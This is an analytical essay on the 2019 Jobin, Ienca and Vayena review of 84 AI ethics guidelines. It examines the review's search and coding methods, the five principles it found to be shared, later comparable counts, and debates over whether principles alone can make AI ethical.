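# The 2019 Study of 84 AI Ethics Guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena

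## How did the study choose and read its 84 documents?

"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" is a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of the Health Ethics and Policy Lab at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. They gathered 84 documents in which companies, governments and other organisations state ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), labelled the passages on ethics, and counted how many documents mentioned each principle. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm), responsibility, and privacy. The documents differed considerably on what these words mean and what they require.

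*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article on 2 September 2019 as a "Perspective", a label for pieces that survey a field and take a view of it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had released a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in June, with the same sample and the same count for every principle. The differences are small (the journal version moves one document from the British column to the American). Most of the checks an outsider can make on the method depend on an appendix in the preprint, which lists each document's date and issuer, the section the researchers read, and how they found it.

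### A wave of soft law

The oldest document in the sample is the principles of robotics issued in 2011 by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British science funder. Three more documents appeared by the end of 2015 and six in the autumn of 2016. Those from 2018 include texts by Google, the German software company SAP, the leaders of the G7 countries, and NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena report that 88% of the sample came out after 2016. That figure includes eight undated documents, but even without them, 66 of the 84 are dated after 2016.

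Documents like these are soft law, meaning rules or recommendations that guide conduct without legal force. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University explain that any organisation can write soft law, revise it when the technology changes, and apply it across borders, while legislation is slow and limited to its jurisdiction. Its weakness is enforcement. Their project found 634 soft law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, and only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

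Soft law can still influence binding law. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had appointed, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, just in time for the sample. Five years later, EU lawmakers cited those guidelines in the preamble of the AI Act. Recital 27 lists the group's seven non-binding principles, and under Recital 7 the common rules for high-risk AI systems should take the guidelines into account.

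Jobin and colleagues cite critics who suspect companies of using lofty principles to turn social problems into technical ones, or to keep regulators away. Ienca and Vayena (2020) raised a similar concern in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a follow-up report for the Council of Europe. They warned that private firms have a conflict of interest and may promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules.

Either way, it matters whether the documents agree. A legislator can build on principles that many different organisations share in substance, but can do much less if they share only a vocabulary. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena therefore asked whether these groups were converging on what ethical AI should be, and whether their differences could be reconciled.

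### The search

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had no single database of AI ethics guidelines to search. Such guidelines are grey literature, meaning reports, web pages and policy papers that scholarly databases do not index. They therefore carried out a scoping review, which maps what exists on a subject without grading its quality. They adapted their protocol from PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews in medicine, and tested the protocol before collecting data.

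They started from four web pages where other people had already collected such documents. The philosopher Paula Boddington kept one, the roboticist Alan Winfield kept another on his blog, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, kept the other two. The pages yielded 68 records, of which 30 met the inclusion rules. Removing duplicates left 27.

The researchers then searched Google with six English queries ("AI principles", "AI guidelines" and "ethical AI", each also with "artificial intelligence" spelled out), using a private browser window, logged out of their accounts and with cookies erased. They opened the first 30 results for every query, 180 links in all. They found ten new documents on pages that set out principles, and three more through articles that mentioned principles published elsewhere. For results 31 to 200, a further 1,020 links, they looked only for the principles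 themselves and found 15 more documents, which brought the total to 55.

The authors then searched the full text and reference list of every eligible document, following citations until they found nothing new. This added 17 documents. They also monitored new releases during the analysis, until 23 April 2019, and added 12 by hand, which brought the total to 84.

Following citations from documents already in the sample led to DeepMind's principles, an Intel policy paper and a World Economic Forum white paper on discrimination, all of which the six queries and 1,200 links had missed. But this method can only find documents that others in the network cite. Running out of new citations ("theoretical saturation" in the paper) means that the search has exhausted the network, and some guidelines may lie outside it. *Soft law 2.0*, a fuller account of the Arizona State University project, reports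 158 sets of principles among its 634 programmes. That project ran to the end of 2019 and used its own definitions, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but it is safer to treat the 84 as a large sample than as a complete count.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its widely cited AI principles in May 2019, about a month after the study's cut-off date, so they are not among the 84 documents. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a later review of 200 documents, mistakenly lists the OECD principles as one of the 84.

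The authors concede most of this, writing that searching grey literature is inevitably harder to repeat and more open to bias than searching a database of journal articles, and that their sample may lean towards English. They answer the first point by citing their piloted protocol. They answer the worry that Google tailors its results to the user by saying that their search was broad. This is a good answer, because it matters little whether a page ranks fifth or fiftieth if you read 200 results. The private window helps less, since Google can still see roughly where the user is. The authors also don't give a date for the queries, so nobody could repeat them exactly.

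### What counted as a guideline

The study included a document only if it was written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, was issued by an institution, referred to AI or something close to it in its title or description, and expressed a moral preference for some course of action. According to the preprint's appendix, the researchers chose those five languages because they spoke them.

The appendix defines the last two conditions broadly. A title could mention algorithms, machine learning or "automated" systems instead of AI, which is how a German report on self-driving cars qualified. A text counted as normative if it was presented as a set of principles, expressed a commitment to certain values, or simply used prescriptive language such as "should" and "must". So the 84 include short lists of corporate principles, but also the United States government's strategic plan for AI research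 and a long report on the malicious use of AI that ends in four recommendations. If a research plan does not mention dignity, its writers have not necessarily rejected it, since they were writing for a different purpose.

The authors also made exceptions to their own rules. They excluded blog articles, academic articles and anything by an individual author. Yet the sample contains a blog post by Unity, a company that makes software for video games, and the AI4People framework, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in the academic journal *Minds and Machines*. It also contains ten principles from the group Women Leading in AI, for which the journal article's reference leads to a piece by a single named writer on the site Towards Data Science. All three were among the 12 documents the authors added by hand. Perhaps they meant to exclude commentary on AI ethics but not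 statements that an organisation posted on its blog. Ienca and Vayena explicitly allowed blog posts in 2020. Three documents cannot change any total by much, but the appendix does not explain the exceptions.

### Who issued the documents

| Type of issuer | Documents |
|---|---|
| Private companies | 19 |
| Government agencies | 18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 9 |
| Intergovernmental or supranational organisations | 8 |
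| Non-profit organisations | 7 |
| Professional associations and scientific societies | 7 |
| Private-sector alliances | 4 |
| Research alliance, science foundation, union federation, political party | 1 each |
| More than one type | 4 |
| Not classifiable | 4 |

Public bodies, including intergovernmental organizations, issued 26 of the documents, and companies and private-sector alliances issued 23. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena took these similar counts as a sign that AI ethics concerns both sectors. Twenty-four of the documents address only the issuer's own staff, members or a similar group, 27 address several groups, and 13 do not name an audience.

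The table counts documents, and some organisations issued more than one. The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, has three. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), IBM, Microsoft, Intel and the US National Science and Technology Council have two each. These six issuers account for 13 of the 84 documents, and the two IEEE entries are successive versions of the same text. Counting each issuer once would reduce the sample to 77. *Who should write the rules for AI?* (Science|Business, 2019) mistakenly reported that the researchers had counted "84 groups around the world".

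Without the seven surplus documents from repeated issuers, the five leading principles would each still appear in more than half of the documents, but a sixth might too. Privacy is the least common of the five, with 47 of 84 documents. Even if all seven surplus documents mention it, it would appear in 40 of the remaining 77. Beneficence, the duty to do good, appears in 41 of 84, just under half. If none of the seven mention it, its share would rise to 41 of 77, just over half.

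### From passages to principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena did not always read whole documents. The appendix states that they considered only one section of five of the 84. For example, they used the part of the House of Lords report on AI in the UK that proposes an "AI code", and the part of India's national strategy on ethics, privacy and security. For many other documents, the appendix identifies a list of recommendations, an executive summary or a conclusion as the relevant text. This is sensible when a strategy paper has one chapter on ethics, but the count could miss a principle that appears elsewhere in the document. The risk is greatest for subjects that a writer would put in another chapter, such as energy use or jobs.

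The researchers analyzed the documents by coding them, which means attaching labels, or codes, to passages so that similar passages can be grouped. In the first round, one researcher used the software NVivo to tag all the relevant text, creating the codes while reading instead of fixing them beforehand. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180, or about 14 per document, concerned ethical principles. The rest covered topics such as data quality, taxation, whistleblowing, and who designs and who uses the systems.

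Two researchers then grouped the codes into categories and the categories into broader ones. They drew on existing literature in moral philosophy to group the ethical codes, so the final headings came partly from that literature and partly from the documents. This produced thirteen categories. The researchers merged two of them into others with similar meanings (they do not say which two), leaving the eleven principles reported in the study.

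For example, a bank's guidelines might say, "An applicant whom the system turns down must be able to learn why, and to appeal." A coder might label the right to learn why "explainability" and the right to appeal "challenge". In the study's scheme, explainability belongs to transparency, and challenge belongs to justice and fairness, so the document would count once towards each of these two principles. It would count no more if it devoted ten pages to them, because the published totals are numbers of documents, not passages.

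Another coder might have read the right to appeal as a matter of accountability, which falls under responsibility. The 1,180 codes depend on judgements like this throughout. Researchers usually guard against this by having two people code the same text separately and reporting how often they agreed, typically with a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. Jobin and colleagues report no such figure. Their limitations section says that two reviewers coded independently to reduce subjective bias. This doesn't fit well with their description of the method, in which one researcher did the first full round and the second joined for the grouping. Two researchers with a background in ethics did check the categories for consistency, but this check would not have revealed a passage that the first coder had overlooked.

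The choice of headings was also a judgement. Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice are the four classic principles of medical ethics, so it is not surprising that a health ethics group used them. The group put safety and security under non-maleficence, though an engineer might well have given them their own heading. Corrêa and colleagues ended up with 17 principles. They also released their dataset openly, while the 2019 appendix lists the documents, rules and categories but not the coded passages. Outsiders can therefore check which documents the group read more easily than how it interpreted them.

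In 2020 Ienca and Vayena removed some of the human judgement by turning the 2019 codes into automated word searches. They translated the codes into five other languages and treated a theme as present if a document contained at least one match. They also read the documents manually using the same eleven categories, so the later report does not test those categories independently. Word searches have the advantage of giving the same result every time, but they can miscount themes. For example, "communication" is one of the codes for transparency, so a search could count a document as covering transparency when it uses the word only to refer to telephone services.

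## Which principles do the documents share, and do later counts agree?

Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents and solidarity in only six. None of their eleven principles appeared in every document. The table lists all eleven, with the number of codes the researchers grouped under each.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Codes under the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
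| Transparency | 73 | 87% | 8 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | 16 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | 9 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | 4 |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | 2 |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | 6 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | 7 |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | 1 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | 4 |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | 1 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | 3 |

The counts add up to 444, so the average document mentioned just over five of the eleven principles.

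### The authors' explanations

Jobin and colleagues think transparency may be the most common principle partly because it makes other principles possible. For example, nobody can check whether a bank's lending system discriminates if the bank will not disclose how it works. They took this idea from Turilli and Floridi, who argued that transparency can enable or impair other ethical practices. They may be right, but a count of documents cannot show whether they are. The transparency heading also includes "communication", so some of the 73 documents counted under it may promise little more than to keep customers informed.

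Jobin, Ienca and Vayena note that more documents mention non-maleficence than beneficence, and infer that issuers care more about preventing harm than about doing good. They suggest this may be due to negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones, or to issuers wanting to keep developers in check as a precaution. The way the study groups principles probably contributes to the gap too. Security falls under non-maleficence, so a company that promises to protect its software from hackers counts as addressing harm.

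Jobin, Ienca and Vayena worry that sustainability, dignity and solidarity, the three rarest principles, may be overlooked in mainstream AI ethics. They consider this a particular problem for sustainability because AI uses so much energy. Solidarity mostly comes up in connection with job losses, and they would like more attention to humanitarian uses of AI. The three principles may look rarer than they are partly because the researchers read only one section of certain documents.

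### What "convergence" means

The study describes a convergence around five principles, each mentioned in more than half of the 84 documents. The number five depends on that threshold, since privacy appears in 47 documents and beneficence in 41. A threshold of two thirds would remove privacy and leave four principles, while a threshold of 45% would add beneficence and make six. The halfway point doesn't match either of the two largest drops in the counts, which are from responsibility (60) to privacy (47) and from trust (28) to sustainability (14).

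The study counts documents from 2011 to 2019 together and does not compare earlier ones with later ones. It therefore cannot show that organisations are moving closer together, which the word "convergence" also suggests.

It is also easy to read the result as saying that most of the documents share all five principles. The totals don't show this either. Eleven documents do not mention transparency and 16 do not mention justice. Even if these are 27 different documents, 57 must mention both. Another 24 lack non-maleficence and 24 lack responsibility. If none of these gaps overlap, 75 documents lack at least one of the four principles, and only nine must mention all four. Adding the 37 documents without privacy gives 112 gaps, more than enough for every document to have one. So the totals are compatible with no document mentioning all five. (If every document mentioned exactly four of the five,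 there would be 336 mentions, and there are only 308.)

The totals for each principle show only that between 0 and 47 documents mention all five, and the study does not report the actual number. They also imply that at least 28 documents mention four or more. If mentioning one principle had no bearing on mentioning another, about 17 documents would mention all five. The real number is probably higher, because a long report has more room to cover every principle than a short list does.

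### Wide and narrow headings

A document counts towards justice and fairness if it raises any of 16 ideas, including equality, bias, diversity, redress and access, but towards dignity only if it mentions dignity. This gives justice a large advantage in the count. If the researchers had split justice and fairness into non-discrimination, inclusion and the right to appeal, each would have appeared in at most 68 documents, and probably far fewer.

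Breadth doesn't fully explain how often a principle appears, though. Privacy has only two codes but appears in more than half the documents, while freedom and autonomy has seven and appears in fewer than half. The result for privacy is in one respect more impressive than that for justice, because all 47 documents at least concern personal or private information. Narrowness also doesn't fully explain why sustainability, dignity and solidarity are rare. Merging all three into one heading would give a total of at most 33 documents, and only if no document mentioned more than one of them.

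The choice of headings can also hide agreement. In their 2020 report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena separately counted the documents that call for promoting human rights or warn against violating them, and found 62 out of 116 (53%). That would count as convergence by the 2019 standard, but human rights is not one of the eleven principles, so it could not have been among the five.

### Later counts

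In the same report, Ienca and Vayena repeated the 2019 count on the 116 documents, using the same eleven headings. The order hardly changed. Transparency appeared in 101 documents (87%), justice and fairness in 97 (84%), non-maleficence in 84 (72%), responsibility in 79 (68%) and privacy in 74 (64%). Beneficence appeared in 58, exactly half. Sustainability and dignity each appeared in 20, and solidarity in ten. Privacy changed the most, rising by eight percentage points, but Ienca and Vayena had also added "confidentiality" to its codes.

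A smaller comparison used stricter rules. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, examined 22 guidelines. Some later writers give the number as 21, which was correct for the preprint, Hagendorff (2019); the published article added the AI Now Institute's 2019 report. (The confusion has spread to the percentages. Corrêa and colleagues report 21 documents and 77% for accountability, privacy and justice. This appears to be the preprint's 17 mentions divided by the article's 22 documents. Out of 21, the share would be 81%.)

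Hagendorff, of the University of Tübingen, searched Google and several academic databases, then checked the results against an inventory of guidelines kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. He left out documents more than five years old, and most company policies and national papers, but made exceptions for well-known ones such as Google's principles. He counted a document as covering an issue only if it discussed the issue explicitly in at least one paragraph, unless the whole document was a list of brief points.

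On this test, privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of the 22 guidelines (82%), followed by accountability in 17 (77%). Transparency, safety, and a combined heading for the common good, sustainability and well-being each appeared in 16 (73%). Hagendorff thus found broad agreement on much the same themes, but ranked in a different order. Transparency no longer came first, partly because he counted explainability separately, in ten guidelines. Solidarity reached 50%, compared with 7% in the 2019 study, because he grouped it with inclusion, which the 2019 study had put under justice.

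The gap between harm and benefit also disappeared in the later count, where safety and the common good tied. Different headings explain only part of this change. Even if the 2019 study had merged sustainability with beneficence, the combined heading would have covered at most 55 documents, still fewer than the 60 for non-maleficence. The choice of documents must matter too, which weakens the idea that people who write guidelines generally think more about harm than about good.

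Hagendorff explains the popular themes differently from Jobin and colleagues, arguing that accountability, fairness and privacy suit an industry that likes technical solutions because engineers have built tools for them, or could. This fits the finding that only two guidelines covered the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and poorly paid data labelling. It fits less well with the finding that the common good was as popular as safety, since no software tool measures the common good.

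Hagendorff also suggests that the emphasis on fairness and privacy reflects a male way of thinking about ethics, drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan's contrast between an ethics of justice and an ethics of care. Women made up 41.7% of the named authors, or 31.3% without the AI Now reports. This evidence is thin because Hagendorff could count authors' gender for only 11 of the 22 guidelines, and the AI Now reports, which come from an organisation led by women, also discuss fairness.

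The most useful part of this review may be its table, which marks the issues that each guideline covers. In the preprint's version, eight of the 21 guidelines cover all five of privacy, accountability, fairness, transparency and safety. Five of the eight are also in the 2019 sample, including the European expert group's guidelines and Microsoft's principles. So at least a few documents in that sample mention all five principles, although the 2019 totals would also be consistent with none doing so. The table also supports the suspicion that longer documents cover more issues. Microsoft's list has 75 words and covers six issues, while the longest IEEE document has over 108,000 words and covers 18.

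Corrêa and colleagues summarise a third review, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It grouped the contents of 36 documents into eight themes:

- fairness and non-discrimination, 100%
- privacy, 97%
- accountability, 97%
- transparency and explainability, 94%
- safety and security, 81%
- professional responsibility, 78%
- human control of technology, 69%
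- promotion of human values, 69%

All eight would count as points of convergence by the 2019 standard. The 2019 scheme has no heading for one of them, human control, although 12 of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed also cover human oversight or related controls.

Corrêa and colleagues had the largest sample, 200 documents. They combined AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents with a second collection of 90, removed duplicates and searched the web for more. Team members divided up the documents and recorded the principles in each, and one person then reviewed all the work. They used 17 principles, one of which combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness and appeared in 78% of the documents. The 2019 study counted safety and trust separately, so it has no directly comparable figure. Corrêa and colleagues also recorded 137 descriptions of privacy, equal to about 69% of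 the sample if each came from a different document. They treated beneficence and non-maleficence as one principle, so their count can't be used to compare how much issuers care about harm and benefit.

The next table compares the four reviews for which the closest equivalents of the original five are available.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Ienca and Vayena (116) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
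|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 87% | 73% | 94% |
| Justice or fairness | 81% | 84% | 82% | 100% |
| Non-maleficence or safety | 71% | 72% | 73% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 68% | 77% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 64% | 82% | 97% |

Every figure is above half, but the ranking is much less stable, especially for privacy, which came fifth in 2019 but first or second in the two smaller reviews. The smaller reviews concentrated on broad AI ethics documents, which rarely leave privacy out. The 2019 sample also includes papers on narrower subjects, such as self-driving cars.

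### Are these independent confirmations?

The later counts are mostly not independent of the 2019 study, because the reviews share many of their documents. At least 18 of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines are also in the 2019 tables. The other four are the Beijing AI Principles, the OECD principles, the AI Now Institute's 2019 report and an early draft of the IEEE's guidelines. Ienca and Vayena used the 2019 list as one of the starting points for their later review. They excluded documents from intergovernmental bodies, which had issued eight of the 84, so their review could include up to 76 of the same documents. The Harvard review also includes at least one of the 84, the discussion paper by India's NITI Aayog.

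The categories also overlap. Ienca and Vayena kept the original eleven, and Corrêa and colleagues based their first list of principles on earlier reviews, including the 2019 study, then refined it. Corrêa and colleagues criticise those reviews for using small samples and choosing documents by popularity. The criticism about popularity applies more to Hagendorff, who deliberately picked well-known texts, than to Jobin and colleagues, who used general inclusion rules. However, Jobin and colleagues also followed citations, which favours documents that others cite.

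The 2019 study did not report how often two coders agreed, but Hagendorff read many of the same documents under different rules and also found the main themes in most of them. This agreement makes it less likely that the five principles are just one coder's interpretation. It provides much less evidence about guidelines that none of these researchers collected.

A review of research papers offers a more independent comparison. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* examined 673 studies against six ethical principles that the World Health Organization published in 2021. It found in-depth discussion of inclusiveness and equity in 49% of the studies, transparency in 45%, autonomy in 42%, responsibility in 29%, well-being and safety in 26%, and sustainability in 6%. As in the guidelines, equity and transparency lead and sustainability is neglected, but no principle reached half when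 only in-depth discussion counted. Research papers and guidelines have different purposes, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the review does show how much a threshold of "more than half" depends on what counts as a mention.

### How other writers use the study

Corrêa and colleagues say the 84 documents were for years the largest collection of AI guidelines that anyone had analysed systematically. Writers in different fields now cite the study as a summary of what AI ethics requires. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* repeats the counts for the five most common principles, notes that no principle appears in all 84 documents, and repeats the study's explanation of why transparency appears most often. *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a critique of AI ethics in the workplace, lists all eleven principles in order and treats such surveys as a starting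 point for asking whether guidelines work.

Other summaries make the agreement sound stronger than it is. ORF, an Indian think tank, writes that most guidelines discuss the five principles, which a reader could easily take to mean all five together. It then says more carefully that at least half of the documents refer to each theme, and it acknowledges disagreements. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* goes further, saying in its one-sentence summary that the study found "consensus" on fairness and justice, transparency, privacy and responsibility. That summary leaves out non-maleficence, which appears in more of the documents than privacy does, and any disagreement about what the principles mean.

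In 2020, Ienca and Vayena used the counts to advise the Council of Europe that the five principles marked priority areas for oversight and possibly for binding rules. But a principle's frequency in the guidelines does not show how urgent it is. They partly allowed for this by warning lawmakers not to carry the guidelines' neglect of sustainability, dignity and solidarity into law. They also said that policymakers would first have to clarify what the five principles mean.

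*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* criticizes reviews of this kind, including the 2019 study, for concentrating on convergence. The criticism fits the way many people cite the study, but it is less fair to the study itself. The sentence in the abstract that presents the five principles also reports "substantive divergence" in how the documents interpret, justify and apply them.

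## How do the documents disagree about the principles they share?

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena describe four ways the 84 documents differ: how they interpret a principle, why they consider it important, which issues, fields or people they apply it to, and how they propose to put it into practice. The study does not count how many documents take each view, so a disagreement could involve half the sample or a single document. But its citations often show who holds which view, and they reveal that some of the splits are lopsided.

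### What the five leading principles mean

The documents differ on transparency in all four ways. In some, it means that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions, and in others that the system's owner should disclose information about it. The Toronto Declaration, by the human rights groups Access Now and Amnesty International, calls for disclosing that AI is in use. A position paper by the European Greens calls for disclosing source code, and SAP's principles cover the use of data and the limits of the system. The documents mostly justify transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some give legal reasons or present it as a way to earn trust, and a few connect it with democracy.

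Jobin and colleagues report that audits are supported mainly by data protection offices and non-profits, while companies mostly suggest technical solutions. The evidence for the claim about audits is good, since four of the ten documents they cite come from data protection authorities and none from a company. The evidence for the claim about technical solutions is weaker, because only three of the six documents cited come from companies or an industry association. The other three include a German government commission's report on self-driving cars and the Villani report on French AI strategy, which also calls for audits. Still, *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* supports the idea that an issuer's position shapes its ethics. It compares public bodies, experts and private companies, and finds that they prioritize different principles.

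Justice can mean removing bias from data and software, a right to challenge decisions, which Google and India's NITI Aayog include, or a fair share of the benefits of AI, which the union federation UNI Global wants. Companies mention discrimination less than fairness or bias, while public bodies put particular weight on jobs. Proposed remedies include technical standards, audits, stronger rights of appeal and a more diverse workforce.

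The documents usually use "harm" to mean discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury, though a few include the loss of skills or damage to social well-being. The study has separate headings for discrimination and privacy, so a single warning about discriminatory software could count towards two of the five leading principles. Some documents state that AI should never cause foreseeable harm. Many others imply that some damage is unavoidable, and ask developers to assess and reduce the risk and to settle who is liable. Only three documents explicitly oppose military uses.

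The documents rarely define responsibility, and they assign it to different parties. Microsoft's guidelines for chatbots name developers, a statement by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) names institutions, and the Information Technology Industry Council names industry. Some documents recommend settling liability in advance, and others focus on remedies afterwards. They also disagree about whether to hold an AI system itself accountable, much as one would a person. Jobin and colleagues cite only one document that supports this, by the British software company Sage, and six that always leave final responsibility with humans.

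The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica and UNI Global call privacy a right, while the leaders of the G7 call it a value. The difference can matter in practice because an organisation may trade a value against convenience or profit but needs a much stronger reason to override a right. Some documents propose technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that the results reveal little about any one person. Others call only for compliance with the law, and still others propose new laws for AI.

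Many of these differing positions are compatible. A company can disclose its source code, its use of data and the limits of its system, both to earn trust and to obey the law. The study uses "divergence" both for these differences and for contradictions, such as the one over whether machines should be held accountable. It also contains little about why the documents value justice, responsibility or the avoidance of harm, so its claim that their reasons diverge rests mainly on the example of transparency.

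### Two guidelines for one bank

To illustrate the two kinds of difference, suppose a trade association and a consumer group each publish guidelines for banks that use AI to score loan applications. Both endorse transparency and fairness, so both would count towards those two principles in the 2019 study.

The trade association wants banks to tell applicants that software scored them, and to explain refusals in plain language. It considers lending fair if a bank lends to everyone likely to repay, wherever they live, and to nobody else. The consumer group wants independent auditors to see the source code and the data. It considers lending fair if the bank approves the same share of applicants from every district, because a district's past poverty should not decide who can borrow today.

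A bank can meet both demands for transparency, at some cost, but not both demands for fairness. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants from the north of a city would repay, and 600 of 1,000 from the south. Even if the software predicted repayment perfectly, the bank would approve 80% in the north and 60% in the south under the association's rule. To approve 70% in both, it would have to turn down at least 100 northerners who would repay and lend to at least 100 southerners who would not. Better software cannot remove this conflict, which comes from the two definitions of fairness and the difference in repayment rates.

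### Conflicts between principles

Principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while respecting privacy and autonomy means giving people more control over their data. The bank would face this problem if it checked its software for bias against an ethnic minority. It would need to know which applicants belong to that minority, and some of them may not want to say.

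Their other example is the conflict between avoiding all harm and accepting some harm after weighing it against the benefits. Any method of lending will sometimes refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone the debt then ruins. A strict ban on foreseeable harm would rule out the software, and probably human loan officers too. Weighing harms and benefits avoids this, but the result depends on who does the weighing and whose well-being they count. A bank might count its losses from bad loans, while a regulator might also count the families who could not buy a home.

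Jobin, Ienca and Vayena conclude that these differences leave it unclear which principles should come first and how to resolve conflicts between them, and that this may undermine attempts at a global agenda for ethical AI. They recommend that the issuers seek agreement on implementation as well as on principles, and suggest that settling disagreements may require new procedures for deliberation.

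### Is agreement on principles worth anything?

Two months after the study, the same journal published a sceptical answer, Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt noted that the apparent consensus in AI ethics resembled the four principles of medical ethics. He argued that principles influence what doctors do because other institutions in medicine support those principles, and that AI development lacks all four supports listed in the table.

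| Support | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and duties to a client | Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a legal duty to the patient | Companies' main duty is to their shareholders, and no one has the patient's place |
| Professional history and norms | Detailed codes, revised over generations and after scandals | Developers come from many fields, and their codes are short and theoretical |
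| Proven methods for applying principles | Ethics committees, licensing, precedents from earlier cases | Methods tried mostly in universities |
| Legal and professional accountability | Malpractice law and the loss of a licence | Expulsion from a professional body does not stop anyone from working |

His next premise is that words like "fairness" and "dignity" are "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. The conflict stays hidden until someone applies the word to a case. The trade association and the consumer group could sign the same declaration on fair lending and discover their disagreement only when the bank asked which loans to approve.

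Mittelstadt's final premise is that each moral choice made in turning a principle into a technical requirement needs its own justification. Someone must first derive a more specific norm from the principle and then a rule for the particular system, and each step involves such a choice. He argues that wide agreement on the principle does not extend to the rules people derive from it. He concludes that it is too early to celebrate the consensus, and that principles alone will not make AI ethical.

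This point about justification is the strongest part of the argument, and it would hold even if AI developers had a profession like medicine. But it has limits, because shared principles can exclude some options even when they do not pick one. Agreement that lending should be fair does not settle which of the two rules the bank should follow, but it does exclude charging one ethnic group more out of prejudice.

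The comparison with medicine is less decisive, because it describes what AI development lacked in 2019, and some of that can be built. Medicine also took a long time to develop its ethical safeguards. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and the Nuremberg Code on human experiments followed the atrocities of the Second World War. Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, studying real cases inside companies, and holding whole businesses to ethical standards as well as individual engineers. He also accepts that the principled approach could be called a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users. The EU's AI Act, which cites one of the 84 documents in its preamble, partly meets that condition. It imposes binding duties on providers of high-risk systems, but does not oblige them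 to put users' interests first, as a doctor must with a patient's.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls the principles meaningless, because a company can define a word like "beneficence" to suit a product it has already planned; isolated, because neither the technology industry nor the degrees that lead into it take ethics seriously; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. For the last point, he cites the external council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work, which would have had no power to stop a project.

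Munn also cites two studies of software developers. In one, McNamara and colleagues told students and professionals to consider the ACM's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference between their decisions and those of a control group. In the other, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI, who all agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

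These findings are evidence against the idea that reading a set of principles changes how engineers behave. Principles could still have an effect through laws, contracts or company rules. Mittelstadt also cites the McNamara study, along with a review of many studies of professional codes. The review found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

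Munn's most serious charge is that principles are dangerous because they divert money and expertise from better work, but he gives no figures on what the guidelines cost or where the money would otherwise have gone. His preferred alternatives include consulting the groups that AI is most likely to harm, auditing systems, and documenting the data behind them. These are more concrete than most principles but largely compatible with them. Many of the 84 documents already call for audits or for consulting the people affected, and an auditor needs some standard of fairness to apply.

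Defenders of principles make more modest claims than the ones these critics attack. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, argue that principles condense complicated questions into a few ideas that people from different fields can understand and agree on. Principles can then direct research towards the most important problems and form a basis for professional codes, standards and law. *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* accepts some of the criticism of principles as a starting point for rules, but argues that they can also shape a profession's culture, so that its members are more willing to follow rules once they exist. If principles do change cultures, this would answer Munn's complaint about an industry without ethics, but the developers in his two studies show little sign of such a change.

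Whittlestone and colleagues are also dissatisfied with principles. They doubt that the overlap between lists reflects a deep consensus, since the writers may have read the same papers and borrowed from one another. They also see a trade-off between agreement and usefulness. Almost everyone can accept that AI should benefit humanity, because this commits them to very little. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons guides action, but it applies to only one sector and many people reject it.

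Their solution is to work on "tensions", which they define as conflicts between important values or goals where it seems necessary to give up one to achieve another. They propose four to begin with:

- using data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
- making more accurate predictions, against fair and equal treatment
- personalising services, against solidarity and citizenship
- making life easier through automation, against self-actualisation and dignity

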